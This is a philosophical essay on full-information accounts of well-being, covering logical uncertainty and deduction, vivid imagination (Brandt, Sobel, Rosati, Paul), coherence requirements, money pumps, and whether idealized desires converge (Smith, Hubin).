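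Moriarty later offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true, but the sentence is a contradiction. Watson considers its parts one by one, and at each step rules out some possibilities about how its logical words work. By the end he has ruled out every possibility in which the sentence is true, so he declines the bet. On this account, then, thinking does remove possible worlds, and a deduction can give a person new information.

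Elga and Rayo consider the objection that Watson learns only about language. They reply that someone who gains such information may also be correcting a mistaken belief about mathematics. This would probably not satisfy Schwarz, who says that his daughter already knew everything in his explanation, including any facts about words. But the disagreement matters little for informed preferences. If deduction gives the borrower new information, full information includes the result. If it only gives her access to information she already had, she still needs that access to make what Harsanyi calls full use of what she knows.

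Thorstad describes a more radical alternative, Daniel Greco's, in *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of Greco's book. Greco would attribute one consistent set of beliefs to Lewis when explaining how he walks along Nassau Street, and a different consistent set when explaining what he does at the railway, rather than say that Lewis held inconsistent beliefs. Thorstad objects that there is presumably a fact about what Lewis believed, and that two conflicting descriptions are a poor substitute for it. He adds that many philosophers think rationality requires coherent attitudes, and it isn't clear how anyone could apply that standard if there were no fact about whether a person meets it. The same worry applies to Ana, because if she never held all four beliefs at once, it is hard to see what she needs to repair.

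### Being unsure of a logical truth

The other main account of deduction allows people to be uncertain about logic and arithmetic, as they are about the weather. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Pi has only one possible value, so under the ordinary laws of probability she must already be certain of the digit. In practice she would have to compute it, which could cost her more than she stands to win.

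Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016) why probability theory has this result. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. So anyone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability is at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

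Ian Hacking, also writing in 1967, proposed suspending this rule until the person has proved the implication. She can then doubt that the digit is a 7. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle how confident she should be before she has a proof. If the digits are too hard to predict, 10% seems right, because all ten digits are equally likely as far as she can tell.

Their own proposal, logical induction, treats degrees of confidence as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents 50% confidence. Meanwhile a slow process keeps producing proofs. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents for ever, a trader could buy a share every day. Once the proof arrived, she would make 50 cents on each share, and her profits would grow without limit although she had only ever risked a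 fixed amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can do this using a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast. (The technical requirement is that the computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.)

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains intuitively why such a reasoner would be good at mathematics. If the prices did not reflect a pattern that a fast method could detect, a clever trader could use the pattern to make money.

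Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. As time goes to infinity, its confidence in every theorem approaches 100%, its confidence in every contradiction approaches zero, and its beliefs as a whole come to obey the laws of probability. It also learns some things before it has proofs of them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every input, and take far longer on each input than on the one before. Eventually the algorithm becomes confident by day *n* that the *n*th output will be one of those three numbers, long before the program has finished running. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of the earlier ones.

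The algorithm learns patterns eventually, but there is no bound on how long this may take. Its beliefs fully obey the laws of probability only in the limit. It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The borrower's situation fits the idea of logical uncertainty. Before doing the sum, she might be 80% confident that €40,000 would cover the debt, and the calculation removes that confidence just as a letter from the lender would. But we can't use logical induction to determine how much arithmetic an idealized borrower should have done. She would know every theorem in the limit, but the standard guarantees nothing about any particular sum on a given day before that.

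### Which consequences count as information

The claim that the borrower will owe about €61,900 is relevant, true and non-moral, so it is part of full information as defined earlier. A friend with a calculator could tell her this, and she would then be fully informed about the debt even if she couldn't multiply. An account can therefore include the factual consequences that bear on a choice without requiring the person to be logically competent.

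It also makes no difference whether she had a wrong figure in mind or none at all. Full information would correct a false belief if she had added €2,000 for each year and expected to owe €30,000, and it would supply the missing figure if she had never thought about the total.

Ana's conclusion that she is required to give the charity €4,000 is different. It follows from what she accepts, but not from the facts about the charity, however many she learns. It also depends on A and B, her moral beliefs about rescue and distance. If A and B are moral facts, then so is her duty to give, and a list of all the facts would include it. But full information leaves out moral facts. Someone who believes in moral facts can accept this restriction and say that full information is only part of the ideal.

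One truth about Ana's beliefs does count as information, namely that A, B and F together imply that she must give. She can know this without accepting A or B, as an atheist can know what follows from a religious creed. So if full information includes relevant logical truths, Ana learns from it that her four beliefs can't all be true, but not which of them to give up.

Likewise, if the restaurant owner falsely believes that docking wages is consistent with her principle, that belief is non-moral and full information corrects it. She still chooses how to resolve the inconsistency.

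The rule that moral conclusions need moral premises has a trivial exception. From "it is raining" it follows that either it is raining or lying is wrong. But someone who knows that it is raining cannot use this to conclude anything about lying, so it makes no difference to her preferences.

### Means, ends and cruelty

Full information can include the premises and conclusions of means-end reasoning, even though such reasoning begins with something a person wants and so may seem to need an evaluative premise as well. The borrower wants to be free of debt when her savings policy pays out, and the loan would leave her about €21,900 short. Her desire is a fact about her psychology. Together with the terms of the loan, it implies that borrowing would frustrate that desire, which is also a fact.

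But it can't make her turn against the loan. She might see that borrowing will ruin her plan, still care about the plan, and still want the loan, without any reason to think the kitchen is worth it. She has no false belief about the debt or about causes and effects, so her failure is not on Hume's list. Railton rules it out with a separate requirement that the idealized person have no lapses of instrumental rationality. But if she decides that the kitchen matters more to her than being free of debt, wanting the loan is not a lapse.

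Ana's duty does not become information in the same way. Her acceptance of A and B is a fact about her psychology, but together with F it implies only that her own views commit her to giving. This is the logical point that she could know without accepting A or B.

Words such as "cruel", "brave" and "rude", which philosophers call thick, are harder to classify because they both describe and evaluate. A dog trainer, for example, might use a collar that gives a dog a painful shock when it barks. She knows how much it hurts. She also knows that rewarding the dog for keeping quiet would get the same result, though it would take her longer. Does it follow from these facts that her method is cruel?

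Some philosophers think one can separate what a thick word describes from the evaluation it adds. "Cruel" might mean roughly "causing serious pain needlessly", plus condemnation. On this view, full information includes the fact that the collar causes serious pain needlessly, and the trainer could accept that fact without condemning the collar. Others doubt that one can separate the two. Whether the pain is needless, for instance, seems to depend on how much it matters compared with the trainer's time. If they are right, the trainer can't decide whether the collar is cruel without making an evaluation, so its cruelty is not part of full information.

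She may also not know that most people would call her method cruel. That is a fact about how people use a word, like Schwarz's fact about the Fahrenheit scale, and full information can include it. Knowing it doesn't require her to share their attitude. An account can avoid much of the difficulty by giving her, in plainer words, such facts as how strong the shock is and how the dog behaves afterwards, and letting her decide whether to call the method cruel.

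### A person who never misses a consequence

Even if full information includes only factual consequences, someone who knew all of them would be a strange being. Imagine a woman who loves chess. If she were logically omniscient, she would know from the rules alone whether White can always force a win, and she would probably find the game as dull as noughts and crosses. It would be silly to conclude that chess does the actual woman no good. She also couldn't become this being by thinking harder, because, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, a reasoner can always learn more logical facts by thinking for longer.

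One reply is that the ideal needs only the relevant inferences. Elga and Rayo's account of logical competence doesn't require omniscience, but it limits competence to sentences that a person is attending to. The borrower isn't attending to the tenth year of the loan, so on their account she may already be competent. A more sensible test for informed preferences is whether knowing a consequence would change what she prefers. The total debt then counts, but the 87,653rd digit of pi counts only if she is betting on it.

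The chess player is still a problem for this test, because knowing how every game should end would change her preference for playing. Railton's definition helps because it depends on what her informed self would want her actual self to do. Her informed self could still want her to play, just as someone who knows the ending of a detective novel can recommend it to a friend who doesn't.

It can also be hard to tell which inferences are relevant without making them. Elga and Rayo treat thinking about a question as another option, which a person should choose when its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They acknowledge that this threatens a regress, because deciding whether to think also takes thought. The difficulty is a practical one for anyone trying to find out what a person's informed preferences are, but a definition of those preferences can refer to the relevant consequences without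 providing a way to find them.

Some relevant consequences are far too hard for anyone to work out. Suppose a mathematician plans to spend ten years trying to prove a conjecture that is in fact false, and the shortest disproof runs to a thousand pages. If she knew it was false, she would work on something else. Full information already includes ordinary facts that nobody could have known. A fully informed man buying a lottery ticket would know the winning numbers, which no research could have revealed before the draw. Anyone who accepts this can't exclude the disproof merely because it is out of reach, even though it seems harsh to call the mathematician's preference mistaken when nobody alive could have told her.

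Williams counts an unknown fact only if its relevance is fairly close and immediate. He could therefore exclude the lottery numbers and set a similar limit on inferences. That limit would presumably include the borrower's ten multiplications and exclude the thousand-page disproof. But it would have to fall at some number of steps between the two, even though the first step excluded would be as obvious as the last one included.

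## Should the idealized person imagine every option vividly?

The borrower can learn all she needs to know about her loan from a calculator, but true sentences may not be enough for Erik, who has been offered a winter's work at a weather station in the far north. He knows that the sun won't rise for ten weeks, that he will share two rooms with three colleagues, and that no ship can reach them before April. He wants the job, but he pictures himself spending the winter reading by a stove. When he makes himself imagine an ordinary day in February, with the same three voices at breakfast, the same card game and no way of leaving, he stops wanting to go.

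That evening Erik got a better grasp of what the winter would be like, though he learned no new fact about the station. The condition of vivid imagination requires this kind of grasp. Similarly, someone can read that pineapple is sweet and sharp without knowing how it tastes.

Full information already covers part of what imagination provides. "I would be miserable by February" is a true non-moral belief, and a friend who knows Erik well and has worked at the station could tell him so. But Erik might believe his friend and still want the job, because knowing he would be miserable doesn't move him as feeling the misery would. Philosophers who require vivid imagination think his view of the winter is still missing something. Their critics suspect more imagining would only make him feel more strongly about what he already knows.

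### Sidgwick, Brandt and Lewis

Sidgwick's "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" covers both what will happen and how it will feel. In *The Methods of Ethics* he explains why an ordinary forecast falls short. People compare future pleasures mostly by imagining how much they would enjoy each one. He looks for reasons to distrust this method, since an imagined feeling may not show how pleasant the real one will be.

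John Stuart Mill relied on experience instead. As Sobel presents Mill's test, one option is better for a person than another if she is fully acquainted with both and prefers it for itself, not on moral grounds.

Brandt turned the idea into a procedure, cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose that Marta has hated being in water since a cousin held her under at the age of six. She knows that the local pool is shallow and has a lifeguard. The procedure would go like this:

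1. She checks that her aversion is intrinsic, which it is if it would persist when she put the likely consequences of swimming out of her mind.
2. She collects the available information. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, this means the accepted science of her day, facts that rest on publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic.
3. She picks out every item that could have a specific effect on her aversion.
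4. She represents these items to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time.
5. She sees whether the aversion survives. If it would fade, Brandt calls it irrational, and if it would not, he calls it rational.

Brandt allows nothing else to influence the result. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excludes evaluative language, rewards and punishments, the prestige of another person, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. So a friend may remind Marta about the lifeguard but may not tell her she is being silly.

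If Marta's aversion fades, Brandt will say it was irrational all along, even though she never had a false belief about the pool. The procedure has changed an intrinsic attitude, so it has not corrected anything like a factual mistake.

Vivid reflection can also fail to change attitudes that seem clearly irrational. Sennett mentions a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If no amount of vivid reflection would weaken their desires, Brandt has to call those desires rational. He accepts this about desires learned so firmly in childhood that nothing can remove them. Sennett argues that it is speculation at best to reply that the alcoholic has not fully appreciated the facts. At worst, the reply assumes what it should prove, by counting a person's imagination as vivid enough only once the unwanted desire has gone.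 Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts neither strengthen nor weaken, which would be neither rational nor irrational.

Adrian Piper makes a more basic objection in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She thinks Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning, so his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. Marta's case supports Piper's objection. If Marta pictures the shallow pool every evening for a month and her fear wears off, she may just have got used to the thought of water. Brandt could reply that the thoughts have to be true and about the pool. That rules out some tricks, but it doesn't show that the thoughts reduced her fear by giving her a reason.

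Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defines a value, roughly, as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. His ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which requires no course of treatment. Sobel reports the everyday practice behind this condition. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we often try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more afterwards. Erik did this when he imagined his day in February.

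### Accuracy and weight

The main argument for the condition is that without it a person may want an option only because she pictures it wrongly. Erik wanted a winter of reading by the stove, and the station would not have given him one. He resembles the man who wanted what was in the bottle because he thought it was gin, except that Erik's error was in what he imagined rather than in a belief. Sobel defends idealization on similar grounds, comparing it to cleansing your palate before deciding which ice cream you like best.

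In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes someone choosing between two films. She could read all about both and understand every word, but Shemmer says she would have to see them to know what effect each would have on her. He therefore considers a definition on which the idealized person is informed, can understand the information, is instrumentally rational and has experienced all the lives open to her.

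This argument supports imagination only as far as it makes a person's picture more accurate, not for making an accurate picture more vivid. Vividness and accuracy are easy to confuse because a faint picture can be inaccurate. If the winter will be desperately lonely and Erik imagines being a little sad, a more vivid picture corrects him. But if he would get used to the place by Christmas, his evening of imagining may have made February seem worse than it would be. The sensible standard is that the feelings he imagines should be as strong and last as long as those he would have.

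Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in several ways that move us differently. Erik could watch a film of the northern lights over the station or look at a photograph of the bunk room. Both are truthful and vivid, but only the film makes him want to go. Brandt says to represent the facts vividly but doesn't say which representation to use. Erik could look at both, but then what he wants may depend on how long he spends on each.

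The matching standard helps in Erik's case, since he would spend far more of the winter in the bunk room than under the northern lights. It doesn't help when a desire concerns something the person will never experience. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave money in her will to protect a forest. An aerial photograph makes her want to, but a close view of the forest floor doesn't move her. She won't be there, so neither picture is closer to an experience she would have.

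One could accept that such questions sometimes have no answer. A reader called torekp takes a similar view in a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer Gwern that summarizes part of this literature. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, torekp thinks it reasonable to say that neither life is better for her. A theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of "bald" need not settle every case. This is a good reply if such conflicts are rare, but if a change of photograph can reverse most of a person's preferences, she has few informed preferences left.

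Allan Gibbard objects that vivid imagining can distort a person's preferences as well as correct them. A surgeon who loves her work could come to dread operating if she spent every evening vividly picturing the families of patients who might die in surgery. Nothing she pictured would be false, yet it seems wrong to conclude that her love of surgery was a mistake. Brandt requires the picturing to happen at an appropriate time, which rules out doing it during an operation, but the surgeon might do it at home with the same result.

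The surgeon's picture misleads her about probability. A death that happens once in a thousand operations looks the same in imagination as one that happens once in ten. Requiring her to picture the successes in proportion would not help, because nobody can imagine 999 recoveries and one death and feel the right amount about each. The numbers are a better guide to such risks than the pictures.

### Living every life

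Erik has to compare one winter in the north with one winter at home, but many accounts require the idealized person to compare whole lives, including lives very unlike her own. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the ideal behind these accounts a "birds-eye point of view". She argues that nobody could occupy this point of view, which would take in how each possible life looks to the person living it.

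In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains her reasoning with two choices. Someone can compare liquorice ice cream with peach because eating one doesn't change her tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because appreciating the first takes sensibilities that the second would stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change character so completely from one to the other that no settled personality remained to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, but not that such an adviser is impossible.

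Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the idealized person would get her knowledge. crazy88, co-author of a LessWrong post on the subject, identifies two premises in Sobel's argument. The first is that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and the second is that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

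The obvious method, living the lives one after another, fails because memories of earlier lives change what later ones are like. Much of what a first kiss is like, for example, depends on never having kissed anyone before. An idealized person who has already lived twenty lives will remember dozens of kisses when she gets to the life of a sixteen-year-old, so she will not find out what his first kiss is like for him. Changing the order of the lives doesn't help, because nearly every life contains firsts of its own.

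Sobel therefore considers a version with amnesia. The person forgets each life completely before starting the next, so she lives each one as if it were her only life and experiences its first kiss as her first. At the end she regains all her memories at once and compares the lives.

He thinks this fails too. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. The person who recalls the kiss also recalls hundreds of careers, marriages and deaths, and she may judge it from an outlook the sixteen-year-old never had. Remembering so many lives might also drive her insane. An account could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for him would go mad.

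Sobel adds that even an adviser who survived all this could be a poor judge. After experiencing so much perfection, she might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead, like someone who, after a severe brain injury, can see his present life only as a loss compared with his old one. Murphy (1999) quotes the thought behind this objection, that our limitations greatly shape how we can value things. An idealization that removes those limitations may also remove the person's way of valuing things.

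According to Gwern, Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but puts more weight on practical obstacles. Learning enough would take lifetimes, and restricting the information to the science of the person's day, as Brandt does, would make what is good for her change whenever the science did. Gwern replies that these are human limits, which a sufficiently powerful mind would not share. He may be right, but the less that mind resembles a human one, the less reason Erik has to treat its preferences as his own.

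### Replies to Sobel and Rosati

crazy88's post proposes a parliament. The post is about coherent extrapolated volition, a plan for an AI system to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Several versions of the person would develop along different paths, and then vote and trade with one another. Nobody needs amnesia, because each version lives only one life. But the post concedes that no member of the parliament could compare her life with all the others, so she might overrate or underrate parts of it. It also notes that if most paths led to madness, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

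The post's main defence is that the parliament is only a way of estimating what is good for someone, so it only needs to be roughly right. That is a fair defence of a method, but it doesn't help an account that defines a person's good as whatever her idealized self would want. Gwern describes a similar reply by Stephen Campbell, who would have the judge compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking. Campbell notes that we can't compare flavours of ice cream perfectly either.

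Anton Tupa rejects Sobel's first premise. Gwern reports that Tupa thinks a judge could assess a life perfectly well from true statements about it, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. Tupa finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. On this view, Erik's friend can tell him everything that matters by saying how miserable he will be, for how long, and what he will get in return. That seems right if Erik already knows what loneliness is like from other winters. It is less convincing for someone who has never been lonely and has to guess what loneliness is like.

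In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist removes the need for a judge who knows every life. He argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would feel about it from another life. The sixteen-year-old's feelings about his kiss would then count as they are, without anyone having to relive it. But comparing two lives now means comparing the strength of feelings that one person would have in very different circumstances. In a post, crazy88 points out that this is as hard as comparing the feelings of two people.

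Rosati also doubts that a person has to care what her idealized self wants. In Norlin's example, a woman who has no empathy freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self must have empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, and so wants her to stop. But the woman may care no more about this than a man who hates chocolate would care that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie. Norlin replies that whether real people would care about such advice is an empirical question.

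Shemmer quotes Rosati herself as allowing that the informed standpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for it. For example, the woman might want to know why her friends have stopped calling, and her adviser could tell her. Rosati also argues that these accounts identify a person with her current motives and so can't deal with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, would count those ideals among the person's motives. If the woman would like to be kinder, the adviser's empathy serves something she already wants.

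These objections are strongest against accounts that require knowledge of every possible life. Norlin observes that Rosati might accept an account on which a person is fully informed when she knows everything she can know about her options. That much knowledge would be enough for Erik. He doesn't need to know what it would be like to be a monk or a racing driver to decide about the job, and both of his options leave his character much as it is.

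### Experiences that change the person

Some ordinary choices change the person's character. L. A. Paul's example in *Becoming a Vampire* is an offer to become a vampire. Paul says that you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one. You therefore can't compare that life with your present one beforehand, however carefully you think about it.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having that experience or one much like it. Tasting a durian for the first time is an example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Becoming a vampire would be both, and Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child or going to war.

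Critics reply that a person can estimate how valuable an experience will be without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never tried durian can ask people who share her tastes and conclude that she has a one-in-three chance of enjoying it. This method works well for fruit but less well for deciding whether to have a child, because the parents she asks have all become people who love their children, and she wants to know whether becoming such a person would be good for her as she is now.

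Paul's argument is about what a person can know before she chooses. A definition of informed preferences avoids that difficulty because it can refer to what someone would want after the experience, even if she can't find this out in advance. But the definition must then specify whose preferences count. Suppose a woman's idealized self has tried life as a vampire and recommends it. The idealized self knows what it is like, but becoming a vampire may also have given her a vampire's priorities.

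Shemmer gives a less exotic case, in which a man's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The converted self wants the actual man to convert too, but the actual man thinks this would be unreasonable. Since the information didn't settle the matter, the man makes no factual mistake by declining. Shemmer takes such cases to show that the idealized self should give only advice whose justification the actual man, or someone he has good reason to trust, could in principle see. The same test would require the vampire to explain what is good about her life in terms of something the woman already cares about.

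### Picturing other people

Imagination raises a further problem when a choice affects other people. In Hare's example, the creditor had to imagine prison from the point of view of only one debtor. Most decisions affect more people than anyone can picture, so it matters which of them the person imagines.

The follow-up classroom study of meat ethics is a small test of this. Students who watched the factory-farm footage cut back on meat more than those who only read and discussed Rachels's article, but their opinions did not change more. This would be expected if the footage only added weight to a conclusion the students were reaching anyway, although with so few receipts, part of the difference in meat-eating may be due to chance.

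The film may also have made the students' view more accurate. A student can know that farm animals suffer and still underestimate how much, and footage can correct her if it shows typical farms. At the counter, she can smell the burger but can't see the animal, so one side of the choice is already more vivid to her than the other. Footage might reduce that imbalance, but it might also overcorrect if the scene she recalls at lunch is the worst one from the worst farm.

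Accounts could try to prevent this by requiring the idealized person to imagine everyone affected equally vividly. Suppose Leyla manages the waiting list at a children's clinic. She has met one boy on the list and knows the other children only by name. She wants to move him up, although several of the others are in more pain. If she met all the children, she might stop wanting to. Equal vividness would then have removed the effect of her having met only him.

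The remedy works for a short list. With 10,000 names, Leyla could not picture every child, and if she pictured a single typical one, she would stop taking into account how many there are. She could instead learn the facts about each child's pain and give them equal weight. Imagination would still help her understand what the pain is like, but the equal weighting would come from her view of what is fair.

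Not everyone's preferences include that view. A mother whose son is on the list may want him to have the next appointment even though she knows other children are worse off. If she pictured all of them as vividly as her own son, she might no longer put him first, but that wouldn't show she had been wrong about anything. She would be wrong if she thought the other children were in less pain than they are.

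## How coherent should the idealized person be?

Leyla's desire to move one boy up the waiting list conflicts with her belief that the children in most pain should come first. The mother who wants the next appointment for her son has no such conflict unless she shares that belief. An account can require very little coherence of a person or a great deal.

### Four grades

The least demanding grade of coherence is consistency, which means that everything the person believes could be true at once. Ana's four beliefs about saving children fail this test. Full information already makes a person's non-moral beliefs consistent, since truths can't contradict each other, so this grade adds a requirement only for moral beliefs.

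The next grade of coherence requires a person to intend the means to their ends. A man intends to catch the 6.40 train and believes he will miss it unless he sets an alarm, but he goes to bed with no intention of setting one. He fails this requirement even though his beliefs are consistent and may all be true. He can meet it either by setting the alarm or by giving up on the train. The philosopher John Broome stresses that such a requirement forbids a combination of attitudes but does not determine which one to change.

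This requirement applies to intentions, not to everything a person wants. Hills describes a man with five dollars who meets collectors for two charities and wants to give five dollars to each. He can't, but it would hardly be an improvement if he stopped wanting to help the charity that gets nothing. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, likewise argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate.

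The third grade is having transitive preferences, which means that whenever a person prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea fails this test.

Systematic unity, the most demanding grade of coherence, requires a person's specific desires and principles to fall under more general ones. Piet gives money to a hospice, a blood bank, a lifeboat crew and a donkey sanctuary, and cares about each for its own sake. His desires would be more unified if he came to see the first three as ways of helping people whose lives are in danger, and lost interest in the donkeys because they didn't fit. But even without this change, he has consistent beliefs, effective intentions and transitive preferences.

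### The money pump

Preferences can run in a circle even when a person forms them sensibly, and psychologists have found such circles in experiments. For example, suppose Nora compares three holiday cottages two at a time and prefers whichever is better in at least two of three respects.

| Cottage | Quiet | View | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Second | Worst |
| B | Second | Worst | Best |
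| C | Worst | Best | Second |

A beats B on quiet and view, B beats C on quiet and kitchen, and C beats A on view and kitchen. So Nora prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The standard argument against such preferences is the money pump. Suppose Nora has booked A, and a letting agent charges €1 for each change of booking, too little to affect her preferences.

1. She prefers C to A, so she pays €1 to change from A to C.
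2. She prefers B to C, so she pays €1 to change from C to B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays €1 to change from B to A.

She now has the cottage she began with and is €3 poorer. The agent can start again.

The obvious reply is that Nora can refuse the first offer if she foresees all three. She can do slightly better by accepting the first and refusing the second. She knows that if she held B she would pay to change it for A, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A. She prefers C to A, so she can keep C and spend her holiday there for €1.

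People who look ahead can avoid this pump, but Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz have published one that works on them too. The following version is modelled on theirs. Nora has booked nothing, and the agent tells her in advance what he will do. He will first offer her A for a fee of €1. If she declines, he will offer her B with no fee. If she declines that too, he will let her choose between A and C with no fee.

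Nora works backwards. At the last stage she would choose C over A, so declining B when he offers it would get her C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Her first decision is therefore between A with a fee and B without one. She prefers A to B by more than €1, so she pays. But she could have had A without the fee by declining twice.

She could avoid even this by resolving at the start to decline twice and then take A. When the time came, she would have to stick to her plan even though she preferred C. That would save her €1, but only because she would no longer be acting on one of the preferences in the circle.

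The money pumps show that circular preferences can cost a person money if a letting agent exploits them. Nora may never meet such an agent, and a preference isn't mistaken just because it could cost her money. A better reason to exclude circular preferences from the ideal is that they don't settle which option is best for her. If a friend has to book one of the three cottages for her, she would rather have another, whichever he books. Transitivity doesn't require her to rank everything, though. She may have no preference between two of the cottages, and her friend could then book either.

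### Smith's case for unity

Williams thought that imagining an option more fully could change a person's intrinsic desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) and the paper *Internal Reasons*, Michael Smith claims that deliberation changes them mainly by seeking a systematic justification for the person's desires. Overton (1996), reviewing the paper, quotes Smith's summary: "Systematic reasoning creates new underived [intrinsic] desires and destroys old."

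Piet would begin with his desires to support the hospice, the blood bank and the lifeboat. He asks whether some more general desire would justify all three, and finds that a desire to help people in danger would. Adding it would make his desires more unified, so on Smith's view he may think the new set rationally preferable, and he acquires the general desire. He now also wants to support a malaria clinic that he had never thought about. None of his other desires justifies his desire to help the donkeys, so he tends to lose it. His desires change in these ways even though he has learned no new facts about any of these charities.

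Smith also claimed that fully rational people would end up with the same desires, whatever desires they started with. Smith (2004) explains in *Ethics and the A Priori* that without this convergence, the desires of our idealized selves would be too arbitrary to justify anything we do. He accepts that desires may not converge in this way, in which case nobody has reasons that justify actions.

People's desires can converge even if they like different drinks. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith treats tastes as part of a person's circumstances. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the bar that serves good wine. He and a wine drinker therefore want the same thing for anyone with a given taste.

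Sobel thinks this deals well with tastes but not with what Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Some people hold ideals about much smaller matters. They want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others treat clothes as a matter of taste. For Smith's convergence to occur, fully rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and hold the same ideals.

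### Why unity should outweigh a desire

In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. His desires would be tidier if he wanted all the berries and none of the citrus fruit. He asks what error he is making by wanting what he does, and it is hard to name one. Hills makes a similar point about someone who is fond of greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas, each for a different reason. This person may come to love dogs in general, but she isn't irrational if she meets a Scottish terrier and dislikes it.

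Smith compares desires with beliefs, which we think are better justified when they form a unified whole. But the comparison is weak. A scientist who explains many observations with one law has some reason to think the law is true, because the observations may have a common cause. Piet's desires don't describe anything, so a general desire that covers several of them can't be more accurate than they are.

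Smith's best examples are principles. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, notes that people feel rational pressure to make their moral principles more general and unified, and he thinks some intrinsic desires come under the same pressure. He no longer needs to say that all of them do. If Piet defended his gift to the hospice by saying that all suffering matters equally, someone could fairly ask him about suffering elsewhere, because he would have asserted a general principle. If Piet just cares about the hospice, he has asserted nothing that could conflict with his other desires.

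One can also ask why unity should be a standard for Piet if he has no interest in it. Lillehammer raises this problem in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* (2000) for every view on which a person's reasons are what he would want after deliberating soundly from his present desires. If those desires also determine what counts as sound deliberation, then a man who adopts the principle of acting only on false beliefs is deliberating soundly, even though he would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs are false to follow it. If they don't, then he is subject to at least one rational requirement that doesn't depend on what he wants, which such views are meant to rule out.

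Smith can accept that conclusion, because he wants reasons that apply to everyone. The conclusion is more awkward for anyone who adds unity to an account of informed preferences, because the result is supposed to represent Piet. Lillehammer's argument also applies to milder standards, including consistency. But a person with inconsistent beliefs has at least one false belief, and because believing something already involves taking it to be true, she fails by a standard she already accepts. Piet can't find a comparable fault in his donations.

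### Whether different starting points would meet

Hubin allows that better information can change intrinsic desires, as when someone tries to lose his love of thrills after learning that his dangerous sports frighten his family. He also describes a case in which unifying makes two people's desires converge. Both want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. They look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, find none they are willing to assert, and come to want everyone to flourish.

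But he sees no reason why the process should produce convergence between the desires of someone who wants others to flourish for its own sake and someone who wants others to suffer and die for its own sake. Each could correct every false belief and unify his desires completely, and their desires would still differ as much as before. If no actual human is like the second person, that is a lucky fact about human nature and not a result of deliberation, whereas Smith's convergence has to hold for all possible rational beings.

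Deliberation might even make people disagree more. Hubin imagines that he wants income tax to rise slightly more steeply with income than someone else does. As each works out what would justify his view, one comes to want a radically egalitarian society and the other a free market with hardly any state.

The most serious problem for informed preferences is that a person could unify her desires in several equally good ways. Suppose Piet supports three local charities. He could unify his desires to support them under a general desire to help people in danger, or equally well under a desire to support his home town. The first would lead him to give to a malaria clinic abroad, and the second would lead him to give to the town's brass band. Hubin compares this to how many different theories can fit any finite set of observations. If nothing about Piet's present desires favours one general desire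 over the other, there is no fact about which of these two his idealized self would support.

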